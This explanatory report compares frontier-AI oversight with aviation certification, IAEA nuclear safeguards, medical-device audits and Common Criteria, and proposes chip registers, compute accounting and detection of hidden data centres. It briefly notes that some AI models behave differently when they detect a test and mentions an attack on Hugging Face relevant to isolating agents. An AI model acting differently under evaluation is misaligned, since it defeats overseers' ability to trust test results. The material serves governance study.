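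Boeing launched the MAX in 2011 and waited more than five years for approval, although it was a new version of an old aircraft. Frontier developers release several models a year. Certifying each one this way would hold up safer models along with more dangerous ones. The production certificate may be a better precedent, because it is granted to a company that can do the same thing well repeatedly. A regulator could approve a developer's testing and security procedures, inspect them regularly, and review an individual model only if it was much more capable than the last.

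Engineers can calculate the load on a wing from well-understood physics, but nobody can yet inspect a model's weights and predict how it will respond to a new request. This is a good reason to distrust any precise failure rate for a frontier model. It is a weaker objection to the rest of certification, because a regulator can agree on tests in advance or order a company to withdraw a faulty product without a theory of neural networks.

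*The Alignment Trap* (2025), a polemical paper, objects that aviation reached its present safety only after a century of fatal crashes, and that nobody could learn from an AI disaster that ended humanity. Aviation's history supports the first point. In its *Safety Report on the Treatment of Safety-Critical Systems in Transport Airplanes* (2006), the NTSB, the American accident investigator, based its proposals for better certification on four crashes. One was TWA flight 800 in 1996, in which a fuel tank exploded and 230 people died. The FAA took until 2008 to require systems that make the vapour in such tanks less likely to ignite.

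An AI regulator could not wait for a series of disasters on that scale, so it would have to learn mostly from smaller incidents. The attack on Hugging Face killed nobody, but the published investigations are detailed enough for a regulator to start writing rules on how developers should isolate their agents during tests.

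## International nuclear inspection and proposals for an AI equivalent

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check whether states are diverting nuclear material to weapons. They have to allow for governments that lie, whereas a government that does badly in an ICAO audit is usually short of inspectors or money. People who want to verify an AI agreement between rival states therefore often start from the IAEA's methods.

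### How the inspections work

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to accept inspections, known as safeguards, of all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities. The treaty does not oblige the five nuclear-weapon states it recognises (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) to accept inspections. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, the five let the International Atomic Energy Agency check selected facilities under voluntary agreements, and may withdraw material from its checks. India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the treaty, accept inspections only of particular sites or materials.

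For a state without nuclear weapons, the process that IAEA (2022) sets out in its safeguards glossary works roughly like this:

1. The state signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the agency.
2. It declares its nuclear facilities, their design and the material in each, and reports changes.
3. Plant operators measure what enters and leaves each area and regularly take stock. This is material accountancy.
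4. The agency puts seals on containers and cameras in storage areas, so that it can tell if someone has moved material between visits.
5. Inspectors compare the plant's records with the state's reports, count and weigh items, and take samples. They also wipe surfaces for tiny particles that could reveal undeclared work.
6. The agency draws a conclusion about the state. If it suspects a violation, the matter goes to its Board of Governors, made up of 35 states.
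7. If the Board finds that the state has broken its agreement, it reports this to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions unless a permanent member vetoes them.

### How much material matters, and how soon

The agency plans its work around the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material for which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. It also estimates the conversion time, the time a state would need to turn the material into metal parts for a weapon if it had prepared everything else. Uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, makes up about 0.7% of natural uranium.

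| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Usual goal for detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as oxide | 1 month |
| Uranium enriched to 20% or more | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as oxide | 1 month |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

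These figures are conventions. The Nagasaki bomb, for example, contained about 6 kg of plutonium, less than a significant quantity. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the agency's principle that detection time should roughly match conversion time. The monthly goal does not meet this standard for plutonium metal, because a well-prepared state could finish the bomb parts before the next routine check.

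### A small material balance

At the end of each accounting period, the operator calculates the "material unaccounted for":

(opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

Suppose a factory that makes plutonium fuel starts the year with 300 kg of plutonium, receives 1,000 kg and ships 950 kg. According to its records, it should have 350 kg left, but it measures 347 kg, so 3 kg is unaccounted for.

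A gap of 3 kg can occur without theft, because no scale is perfect and some powder sticks to the equipment. The IAEA expects a measurement uncertainty of about 0.5% at such a factory, or 5 kg on the 1,000 kg that passed through, so a gap of this size is unremarkable.

The same uncertainty could hide a bomb's worth of material. To keep false alarms to no more than 5% of cases, the agency can raise the alarm only when the gap exceeds 8.2 kg. A state that took 8 kg would then set off the alarm slightly less than half the time. The chance of an alarm would reach 95% only if the state took about 16 kg, or two significant quantities. At a factory a tenth of the size, the uncertainty would be 0.5 kg, and the agency would almost certainly notice the loss of 8 kg.

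Large plants therefore need safeguards beyond accurate accounting. Seals and cameras make it harder to remove material unseen, and some operators give the agency nearly continuous data so that it can check the material balance more often.

### Safety standards and peer reviews

The IAEA also publishes standards on the safety of reactors, waste and radiation. They bind the agency's own operations and the projects it assists, but each state decides whether to put them into its law. At a state's invitation, the agency sends foreign experts to review a power plant or the national regulator. The experts make recommendations and usually return within a few years to check what has changed, but they cannot close a plant. Parties to the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety must submit reports for the other parties to review, but there is no penalty for a poor report.

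Such reviews can miss the main problem. A team that visited Japan in 2007 found the nuclear regulator effectively independent of the agency that promoted nuclear power, although both belonged to the same ministry. A commission appointed by Japan's parliament later blamed the 2011 Fukushima accident on collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's operator.

An international AI agency could begin with peer reviews of national regulators, much like ICAO's audits of governments. These reviews would not catch a state hiding a training run.

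### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq had joined the NPT and had a comprehensive safeguards agreement. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave the IAEA much broader powers there, and its inspectors discovered a secret programme to enrich uranium and design a weapon. Some of the work had taken place in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha, a research centre that inspectors had visited regularly.

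The IAEA had concentrated on whether a state's declaration was correct. In Iraq it learned that it also had to check whether the declaration was complete. It began a reform in 1993 that led in 1997 to the Additional Protocol, an optional addition to a state's safeguards agreement. A state that accepts the protocol must declare more, including its uranium mines, and let inspectors visit more places at short notice. By about 2021 the protocol was in force in 136 states, according to the IAEA.

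The agency can then draw a "broader conclusion" that all of a state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. It considers the steps by which the state could acquire a weapon and looks for signs of each one. An AI inspector could do the same, because a country that wanted to train a forbidden model would need chips, electricity, engineers and a building, and would have to hide all of them.

### North Korea

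North Korea's comprehensive safeguards agreement took effect in 1992. The country declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion. The IAEA's analysis of samples suggested that North Korea had done so several times, and American satellite images showed two sites that might hold undeclared waste. In February 1993 the agency asked to inspect them. North Korea refused, and the next month it announced that it would leave the NPT.

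North Korea suspended its departure from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and froze its plutonium production under a 1994 deal with the United States, and inspectors monitored the freeze. It expelled them at the end of 2002, and in January 2003 it again declared that it was leaving the treaty. It tested its first weapon in 2006. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has had no inspectors there since 2009. IAEA (2020) describes how the agency monitors the programme from outside and stays ready to verify it if North Korea lets inspectors back in.

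*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a proposal to control AI through its hardware, presents the IAEA as a vital role model and cites North Korea as evidence that the agency's several layers of checks make cheating detectable. Chemical analysis did expose the cheating, but detection did not stop North Korea from building weapons. A state that can leave a treaty when inspectors catch it may lose less by cheating than the treaty's drafters intended.

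### Iran

The same proposal gives the agency too much credit for uncovering Iran's secret enrichment plant. An exile opposition group announced the plant's existence in August 2002, and IAEA inspectors visited the following year. By taking samples and asking questions, the inspectors then found much of what Iran had left out of its declarations.

In 2006 the Board reported Iran to the Security Council, which ordered it to halt some of its nuclear work and imposed sanctions when it did not. A deal in 2015 suspended the sanctions and limited enrichment to 3.67%. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran later enriched uranium to as much as 60%, which needs little further enrichment to reach the roughly 90% used in weapons.

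#### The loss of access

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement, mainly because it had not explained traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day. The agency planned to inspect it the next day, but Israel began bombing Iran before inspectors could visit. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) reports that the IAEA still does not know exactly where the plant is.

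Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA after the attacks. In September 2025 the two agreed in Cairo to resume full inspections, but the plan stalled when European governments brought back UN sanctions, according to Qazinform's *IAEA urges wider access in Iran as Tehran rejects new resolution*. A new war began on 28 February 2026, with further attacks on nuclear sites. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant in September, but Iran has kept them away from the bombed sites. On 15 November its deputy foreign minister said they would not be allowed in until the war ended permanently and Iran's conditions were met (La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026)). He suggested that the agency's request for access was probably meant to learn how well American weapons had worked.

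The agency estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60% when the attacks began. If all of it were enriched to 60%, it would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* reports that the agency believes more than 200 kg is still at one site, though nobody outside Iran can check.

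In its November report, the IAEA said it could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. This resembles a financial auditor's disclaimer of opinion. It is evidence that the checks have broken down, but not that Iran is building a bomb.

#### The referral

Under the agency's statute, the Board "shall" report non-compliance, but it can choose when. According to ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026), the Board put off the decision three times. On 9 September 2026 it voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran. Russia and China voted against, and both can veto any Security Council action. Such action is unlikely, according to Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

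An AI agency would share two weaknesses that Iran's case exposes. Its findings would matter only as much as powerful states wanted them to, and a war could undo years of accounting in a few days. If the agency kept a register of data centres, it would also be close to a list of targets. The largest data centres are easy to find anyway, but a state that feared attack would have a reason to leave smaller ones off the register.

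### Calls for an IAEA for AI

In May 2023 three of OpenAI's leaders, including Sam Altman, wrote that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The agency would inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. It would cover only projects above a threshold of capability or resources such as computing power, and they did not think the models of the time needed such oversight. The proposal would therefore have placed few restrictions on OpenAI in the short term.

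António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said the following month that he favoured the idea but that only member states could create such an agency. In September 2026, the Call for Control asked states to explore a new institution but left its form open. Alexander Stubb, who launched the Call with Jonas Gahr Støre, said they both preferred a body similar to the IAEA within the UN, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*. He wanted to keep other options open so that nobody would reject the plan just because it involved the UN. Støre said he would welcome the G7 and the G20 taking up the issue because they are more focused than the UN.

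Guterres welcomed the Call the day it appeared (WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026)). On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, he asked states to agree on a multilateral framework within a year and set up independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). A year would be very fast compared with nuclear inspection. President Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in 1953, it was founded in 1957, and states concluded the first comprehensive safeguards agreements only in 1972.

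In return for inspections, the NPT also offered states help with peaceful nuclear technology and a promise by the nuclear powers to negotiate disarmament. The participants in Barbados asked for shared regional pools of AI chips. An AI agency that controlled access to such pools would give poorer countries a reason to join, but not the United States or China, which already have the chips.

Researchers have different institutions in mind for AI. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes four models from earlier work: a scientific panel like the one on climate change, a standards and monitoring body like the IAEA, a programme to widen access to AI, and a joint safety laboratory like the physics centre CERN. Of these, only the monitoring body would need inspectors. The UN already has a scientific panel on AI.

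### What inspectors would count

Most proposals would count advanced AI chips in place of uranium. Data centres would correspond to nuclear plants, and large training runs to enrichment. Chips are a reasonable choice because they are physical objects that few companies can make. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced chip-printing machines.

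But a chip can serve customers in the morning and train a forbidden model at night, so inspectors would have to account for its time as well as its location, which is called compute accounting. The developer in the earlier example has 100,000 chips, which supply 36.5 million chip-days a year. If inspectors wanted to detect a hidden training run of 3 million chip-days, they could tolerate an uncertainty of about 900,000 chip-days, or 2.5% of the total, and still match the nuclear standard of a 95% chance of detection with 5% false alarms. The IAEA expects a stricter 0.5% at a plutonium factory. Measuring chip use should therefore be easier than making sure that nobody had falsified the logs.

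#### Checking declared chips

An inspection system could begin with a register of who owns each chip and where it is, an idea that *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists among its building blocks. Inspectors would visit data centres, compare serial numbers with the register, and use seals and cameras to detect later changes. The IAEA knows that a state can borrow material from another plant during an inspection or replace fuel with dummies. Data centre operators could similarly borrow chips or substitute broken ones, so inspectors would have to visit several sites at once and check that the chips worked.

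Hardware attestation would let inspectors check a chip's settings and software. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip, and the chip uses the key to sign a statement of these. An inspector can check the signature without learning the key. For inspectors to detect a training run this way, the chip would also have to record its work, for instance by regularly saving a fingerprint of the model weights held in its memory.

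The inspector could then choose chips at random and ask the developer which declared run each fingerprint came from. If a secret run used 10,000 of the 100,000 chips, a sample of 44 would have a 99% chance of including at least one of those chips. To check that a declared run was genuine, the inspector could repeat a short section of it on a trusted computer and compare the weights.

| Method | What an inspector could learn | Maturity in 2025–2026 |
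|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Who owns the chips and where they should be | Public data identify the owners of 78% of frontier AI chips, but the locations of far fewer |
| Visits, seals and cameras | Whether the declared chips are there | Usable now if the state agrees |
| Measuring power use and network traffic | What kind of work the chips are doing | Proposed, but it may not cover every case |
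| Repeating part of a training run | Whether the developer described the run truthfully | Researchers have designed methods but still have to settle how to apply them |
| Hardware attestation | What the chip reports about itself | Some chips can report their settings; older ones lack the security, and a state could try to tamper with its own chips |
| Switching the chips off | That no forbidden run is taking place | The most reliable, and the most costly for the owner |

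*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, requires owners to turn off their chips if its technical body cannot confirm by other methods that the chips are doing only permitted work. Inspectors must then keep checking that the chips stay off. This would give owners a strong reason to cooperate with better methods of verification. It would also give the technical body enormous economic power, which states would be reluctant to hand over.

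#### Finding undeclared chips

The AI equivalent of Iraq's secret nuclear programme would be a hidden data centre. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) draws on the IAEA's two questions, whether a declaration is correct and whether it is complete. Completeness is much harder to check for AI, partly because chips are not radioactive, so border guards cannot detect them as they can uranium.

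Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found more emphasis on monitoring declared chips than on finding hidden ones. They cite the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could identify the owners of much of the rest but would leave about a million chips unaccounted for, enough for ten data centres of 100,000 chips each.

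Satellites can reliably spot a data centre with about 10,000 chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100, because it uses around 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment. A data centre with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container. The limit of 10,000 comes from a single open study, so intelligence agencies may well be able to detect smaller sites. But a government that tries to hide a site might conceal even 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

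Whether this gap matters depends on the size of the forbidden training run. The strictest of the eight proposals would ban runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and the most permissive would set the limit at 10<sup>27</sup>. The table uses the earlier assumption that each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second.

| Chips at the hidden site | Time to reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations | Time to reach 10<sup>27</sup> operations |
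|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 290 days |

A site small enough to escape satellites would take far too long to be useful under the looser limit. Under the stricter one, someone could break the treaty within a month in an ordinary-looking building, so inspectors would have to rely on whistleblowers and on tracking chips from the factory onward.

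### Objections to the comparison

#### Software copies freely

Unlike plutonium, a model's weights can be copied, so a thief can steal them and leave the original in place. If a developer publishes the weights, no inspector can get them back.

Advocates of chip controls reply that the agency would focus on the creation of new models, which takes far more computing power than running one copy. Running a million copies also takes many chips. This is a good answer for risks that depend on scale, such as large teams of agents doing AI research, but not for a model that could explain to one person how to make a biological weapon. An agency would have to keep that model from being stolen or released, so its inspectors would need to check security as well as chips.

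#### Better algorithms need less computing power

The energy needed to enrich uranium has fallen since the 1940s, but a uranium bomb still needs kilograms of enriched material. There is no known equivalent minimum for the computing power needed to train a dangerous AI model. If that requirement fell by two-thirds each year, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 1,200 in four years, and satellites might no longer detect the site.

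Koopmanschap and Barten accept that the threshold would have to fall over time and that hidden sites would become the weakest point. They expect the tracking of new chips to remain more reliable, because each chip can be registered at the factory. States could also restrict research into more efficient training, but inspectors would find it much harder to monitor researchers' ideas than to count chips. Chip controls would realistically work only for a limited time, and states would have to use that time to find a better approach.

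#### Nobody agrees on a dangerous quantity

The IAEA can use the same threshold, 8 kg of plutonium, everywhere. The eight AI proposals share no such figure. Four set no threshold, and the strict limits in the other four differ by a factor of 1,000.

The nuclear yardstick is also a rough convention, and the agency has worked with it for decades. States could set an AI threshold as a number of computing operations without claiming that every run above it is dangerous. They would have to revise it often, because AI changes in a way that the physics of plutonium does not. A treaty could leave the revisions to a technical committee, as long as member states were willing to be bound by a limit they had not negotiated.

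#### Military secrecy

Governments will not want foreign inspectors in data centres that run military or intelligence systems. The nuclear rules allow states to keep some activities secret. A state may ask the IAEA to draw a separate accounting boundary around a commercially sensitive process, so that inspectors measure the nuclear material going in and out without watching the process. A state may also withdraw material from safeguards for a permitted military use, such as submarine reactors, after making arrangements with the agency.

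Inspectors under an AI treaty could measure a military site's electricity use and network traffic from outside. Exempting military sites would be dangerous, because a state could do its forbidden training there. The draft treaty would vary the checks according to how sensitive each site is and how likely it is to be used for AI, but it does not simply exempt the armed forces.

The New START treaty is a precedent for inspecting very sensitive military sites. Under it, American and Russian inspectors visited each other's missile bases and counted warheads, which were covered to hide their design. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. The treaty showed that rivals can agree on what inspectors may see, although training runs are harder to count than warheads.

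#### The great powers have not consented

The NPT requires full inspections only in states without nuclear weapons. An AI treaty would instead have to focus on the United States and China, which most need checking because they have the most capable models. Neither has signed the Call for Control, and the Trump administration rejects international control of AI. AAL-4 audits, meant for agreements between such rivals, are not yet feasible.

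New START is better evidence than the NPT that rivals might accept an AI treaty, because it limited the United States' and Russia's own strategic nuclear weapons. Supporters of a treaty usually argue that rivals can cooperate when they fear the same thing, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they drafted the NPT together during the Cold War. But the NPT mainly restricted other countries, and an AI treaty would require rivals to restrict themselves.

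A smaller group of states could begin with the chip supply chain. The Netherlands, which signed the Call, is home to ASML, and most of the other key suppliers are in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States. These governments could make registration a condition of selling new chips, much as they already restrict exports to China. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that it looks difficult to stop a country from later abandoning shared export controls. China could also make more of its own chips outside the register. Even so, the register would give inspectors a starting inventory if the United States and China later agreed to let them in.

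## Medical devices and security products: one assessment accepted by several countries

Nuclear inspection depends on a treaty and an agency with its own inspectors. Medical device regulators and the agencies that certify security software share assessments without either. Each country keeps its own law, and private firms or laboratories carry out the assessments under common rules.

### The Medical Device Single Audit Program

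A company that makes insulin pumps and sells them in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States could face a separate inspection from each country's regulator. Under the Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP), one annual audit can serve all five.

The audit covers the manufacturer's quality system, meaning its procedures for designing, making and monitoring its products. The auditor can check, for example, that the company tests each batch of pumps and investigates complaints, but each country still decides under its own rules whether the pumps may be sold.

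The five regulators run the programme by consensus. The US FDA's *Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP)* page lists the EU, Britain, Singapore and the World Health Organization as observers. Affiliates such as Kenya, Mexico and South Korea use the audit reports but have no say in decisions. According to the FDA's *MDSAP Roles and Responsibilities* (2024), a new regulator must now spend at least three years as an affiliate and two as an observer before becoming a full member. MedTech Europe's *Call to manufacturers* (2026) reports that Britain and South Korea have expressed interest in full membership.

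*MDSAP Updates and Possible Requirement in Brazil* (Levy, Pilgrim and Loh, 2026) reports 7,357 participating facilities in June 2025, up 4.2% from a year earlier.

#### How the auditor grades a failure

The auditor checks the manufacturer against ISO 13485, the international standard for device makers' quality systems, and against the specific rules of each country where it sells. FDA's *Medical Device Single Audit Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2022) explains that the manufacturer chooses and pays the audit firm but cannot reject the individual auditor. Audit firms all use the same formula to set the length of an audit, which makes it harder for them to win clients by offering shorter ones.

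Auditors used to call each failure to meet a requirement "major" or "minor", and countries could differ on how serious it was. GHTF's *Nonconformity Grading System for Regulatory Purposes and Information Exchange* (2012), written by regulators and industry, introduced a five-point scale. The version in FDA's *Guidelines on the use of Quality management system* (2021) works like this:

1. Start at 1 if the failure affects safety only indirectly, as poor record-keeping usually does, or at 3 if it directly affects design or manufacturing.
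2. Add 1 if a recent audit found a failure under the same clause of the standard.
3. Add 1 if the company had no written procedure and also failed to do what the rule required.
4. Add 1 if faulty devices reached the market.
5. Record a total of 6 as 5.

If the pump maker has not shown that its sterilisation process works, the problem is a grade 3. The grade rises to 4 if the previous audit found the same problem, and to 5 if the company has shipped pumps that were not sterile. The company has 30 days from the end of the audit to show that it has acted. The audit firm must alert the regulators within five working days if it finds one grade 5, three grade 4s, fraud or a threat to public health.

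The form deliberately has no overall grade. This would suit AI audits, because their findings have no common unit. An AI auditor could still grade each finding, for example by giving a skipped review a 3, or a higher grade if the developer had skipped one before. Two auditors who found the same failure should at least report it in the same way, though the grades would not measure the probability of a disaster.

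#### Who checks the audit firms

The regulators assess each audit firm over a four-year cycle. They visit its head office every year and watch some of its audits without helping, to see whether its auditors notice what they should. They divide this work among themselves, so Australia's regulator, the TGA, does not take part in every assessment. A firm that passes can still work for all five countries.

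If an auditing firm loses its recognition, its clients have to find another firm, which could affect many manufacturers at once. The programme also has no procedure for ordering a firm to repeat a poor audit. A regulator that distrusts a report can ignore it, ask for a special audit or send its own inspectors.

#### What each country does with the report

| Country | Use of the audit report or certificate |
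|---|---|
| Australia | Part of the evidence for allowing a device on the market |
| Brazil | Can replace an inspection, unless the manufacturer failed the regulator's last one |
| Canada | Compulsory for all but the lowest-risk devices |
| Japan | Can replace a site visit or many of the documents the regulator would otherwise request |
| United States | Replaces routine inspections, but not those prompted by a specific suspicion |

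Brazil now bases 65% of its manufacturing certificates on MDSAP certificates, according to Levy and colleagues, and is considering making the audit compulsory for foreign manufacturers.

The FDA does not let the MDSAP audit replace the inspections it makes before approving the riskiest devices, because the five countries assess new devices differently and disagree about whether the regulator or an outside body should make the final decision on safety. When the FDA has only an MDSAP report, it takes only advisory actions, such as warnings, because the auditors do not have to collect evidence. It would need its own inspection to take a manufacturer to court. An AI audit meant for several regulators should therefore include rules on preserving logs and documents from the start.

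### The PIP breast implants

An assessor can approve a manufacturer's quality system without noticing what goes into the product. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made breast implants that tens of thousands of women received. From late 2002, it filled many of the implants with industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel.

PIP's notified body was TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, which approved PIP's quality system in 1997 and the design of its implants in 2004. These approvals let PIP use the European mark, which opened markets in more than 60 countries, according to Swissinfo's *Tribunal francés dicta indemnizaciones para 371 mujeres por implantes mamarios defectuosos*. Because so many countries recognised the mark, one assessor's mistake had effects around the world, as also happened with the Boeing 737 MAX.

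#### What the assessor missed

TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants examined, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017).

The French courts heard a slightly different account, in which the auditors had checked the purchasing department. They could have found evidence of the fraud. *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, describes how PIP bought no approved gel in 2004 but made about 20,000 implants. PIP had deleted its purchases of industrial gel from its database but had not added fake purchases of approved gel. Its employees hid the industrial gel only when they knew that auditors were coming. French government inspectors discovered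 the fraud in March 2010.

TÜV Rheinland argued that comparing purchases with production was complicated, and that an auditor had no reason to try it without signs of trouble. It added that PIP's implants had ruptured no more often than other companies' until late 2009. The argument about ruptures is fair, but an auditor could also have sent the gel supplier a single letter asking how much it had delivered.

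#### What the courts decided

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. The EU court ruled in 2017 that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, examine devices or read business records, but had to act on evidence that a device might break the rules. The court also held that the notified body's work was meant to protect patients, but left national law to decide when patients could claim compensation. Germany's highest civil court rejected Schmitt's claim later that year.

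In France, a commercial court in Toulon found TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013. An appeal court overturned that judgment in 2015, but the Cour de cassation revived the case in 2018, as Medical Xpress' *Top French court nixes ruling on faulty breast implants* (2018) reports. In a second case, an appeal court ordered the company in 2021 to pay €3,000 to each claimant, according to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021).

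The Cour de cassation confirmed in 2023 that TÜV Rheinland was at fault, because the mismatch between gel and implants should have led to a surprise visit. It sent the question of damages to another court because the lower court had held the company responsible from 2001, before the fraud began. In January 2026 the Toulon court set final compensation for 371 women at between €6,000 and €47,000 each. Their lawyer expects more decisions like this over the next two years.

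The threat of such claims should make assessors more careful, but the claims themselves could bankrupt a small one. DW reports that the 2021 ruling covered more than 13,000 women, so the first payments alone would have come to about €39 million. EU law requires notified bodies to carry liability insurance unless the state takes on the risk. AI evaluators with a few dozen staff would probably need similar protection before a law made them liable to the public.

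#### How the European rules changed

The scandal contributed to a stricter EU regulation on medical devices, adopted in 2017 and in force for most purposes since May 2021. At least once every five years, a notified body must now make an unannounced visit to each manufacturer whose quality system it monitors, and test samples of the devices. For the riskiest devices, it must also compare, where appropriate, the amount of material a company bought or made with the number of finished products. A lead auditor may not normally audit the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row.

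Comparing gel with implants is the same kind of check as compute accounting. Surprise visits would also help AI auditors, since PIP's employees behaved better when they knew that someone was testing them, and some AI models do the same when they detect a test.

### How Common Criteria works

Common Criteria is an international method for evaluating the security of products such as firewalls, smart cards and operating systems. A typical evaluation has four steps:

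1. A government or a group of experts writes a protection profile, the security requirements for a type of product. The profile for firewalls might require secure updates and a record of every change in settings.
2. The vendor writes a security target, which sets out what one particular product does, the threats it should resist and the conditions under which it should be used. The target may follow a protection profile.
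3. A licensed laboratory, which the vendor pays, checks the product against the target.
4. A national certification body reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate.

The certificate gives an Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL) from 1 to 7. As with the AI Assurance Levels, a higher level means the product was examined more deeply, not necessarily that it is safer.

| Level | What the evaluation adds | Recognised abroad at this level |
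|---|---|---|
| EAL 1 | Tests of whether the product works as documented | Yes |
| EAL 2 | The basic design, the vendor's own tests and a search for weaknesses that a basic attacker could exploit | Yes |
| EAL 3 | Fuller testing and checks on how the vendor develops the product | Only under a jointly written profile |
| EAL 4 | The detailed design and source code | Only under a jointly written profile |
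| EAL 5 | A more rigorous description of the design, and resistance to moderately capable attackers | No |
| EAL 6 | Deeper analysis of the design and code, and resistance to highly capable attackers | No |
| EAL 7 | Formal mathematical verification of the design | No |

#### The limit on recognition

About 30 countries belong to the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement. Some issue certificates, while others, such as Cyprus, which joined in August 2025, only accept them. A country without its own laboratory can therefore still use the results.

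The present arrangement replaced one from 2000 in 2014, according to BSI's *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, a page from the German cybersecurity agency. Members previously recognised certificates up to EAL 4. They now accept them only up to EAL 2, plus an assessment of how the vendor fixes flaws, unless the product meets a "collaborative" protection profile that an international group of experts wrote and the members endorsed. Such a profile raises the limit to EAL 4. Members should treat any higher certificate without such a profile as EAL 2, according to Common Criteria's *Certified Products*, so a German EAL 5 certificate for a firewall would count as EAL 2 in Japan.

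Members also check each other's certification bodies. Under a procedure from FMV, the Swedish defence agency responsible for this work, a certificate from a private body is recognised abroad only if the state has licensed the body and overseen that particular certificate.

#### Why states trust the basic tests more

The published rules do not fully explain the limit, but two reasons seem likely. Basic tests follow written steps, so a second laboratory can repeat them and should get the same result. Deeper tests depend on how inventive the testers are, so a weak laboratory's failure to find a way into a product is poor evidence that a skilled attacker would fail.

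Governments also use the most thoroughly tested products to protect secrets. The National Security Agency, which spies on foreign communications, runs the American certification scheme. Another government could reasonably wonder whether the agency would report every weakness it learned about.

Secrecy cannot be the whole explanation, because a smaller group of European countries agreed to recognise some certificates above EAL 4, mainly for smart cards and similar hardware. Their laboratories had worked out detailed common methods of attack. The collaborative profiles apply the same principle that countries accept a deeper evaluation when they have helped decide exactly what the evaluator does.

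#### Cost, delay and old versions

Vendors complain that an evaluation can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and take a year or more, much of it spent on paperwork. Vendors can also make a certificate less useful by choosing convenient assumptions. Windows 2000 earned an EAL 4 certificate in 2002 under a profile that assumed its users were not hostile. The certificate was accurate, but people who connected their computers to the internet needed protection from attackers.

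Each certificate covers one version of a product. Suppose a firewall vendor gets a certificate for version 4.2, then discovers a serious flaw and fixes it in version 4.3. Until the certification body accepts the change, customers have to choose between a certified firewall with a known flaw and a safer one without a certificate. The vendor can avoid a full new evaluation for minor changes by submitting an analysis of their effects, but major changes require more testing.

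AI developers would have this problem far more often. Common Criteria's assessment of how a vendor fixes flaws would stay useful longest, because it covers a procedure rather than a single version, as an aircraft factory's production certificate does.

### What countries could share in AI

Neither scheme assesses frontier AI developers. The table shows a plausible way to divide that work between countries, inferred from how the two schemes operate.

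| Part of the audit | One assessment for many countries? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Governance, such as who approves a release and how staff report incidents | Probably | It resembles a quality system, and auditors can cite documents and interviews |
| Whether the developer followed its own procedures and released the model it tested | Probably | A second auditor with the same records should reach the same answer |
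| Basic tests, such as how often a model refuses an agreed set of harmful requests | Probably, with additions for local languages | Countries can fix the prompts, the number of attempts and the scoring in advance |
| Protection of model weights | In part | Countries could share a check of the controls, but some would want to attempt a break-in themselves |
| Help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons | Probably not | The best questions draw on secret knowledge |
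| Ability to carry out cyberattacks | Probably not at full depth | The results could reveal weaknesses in a country's own systems, or useful methods of attack |

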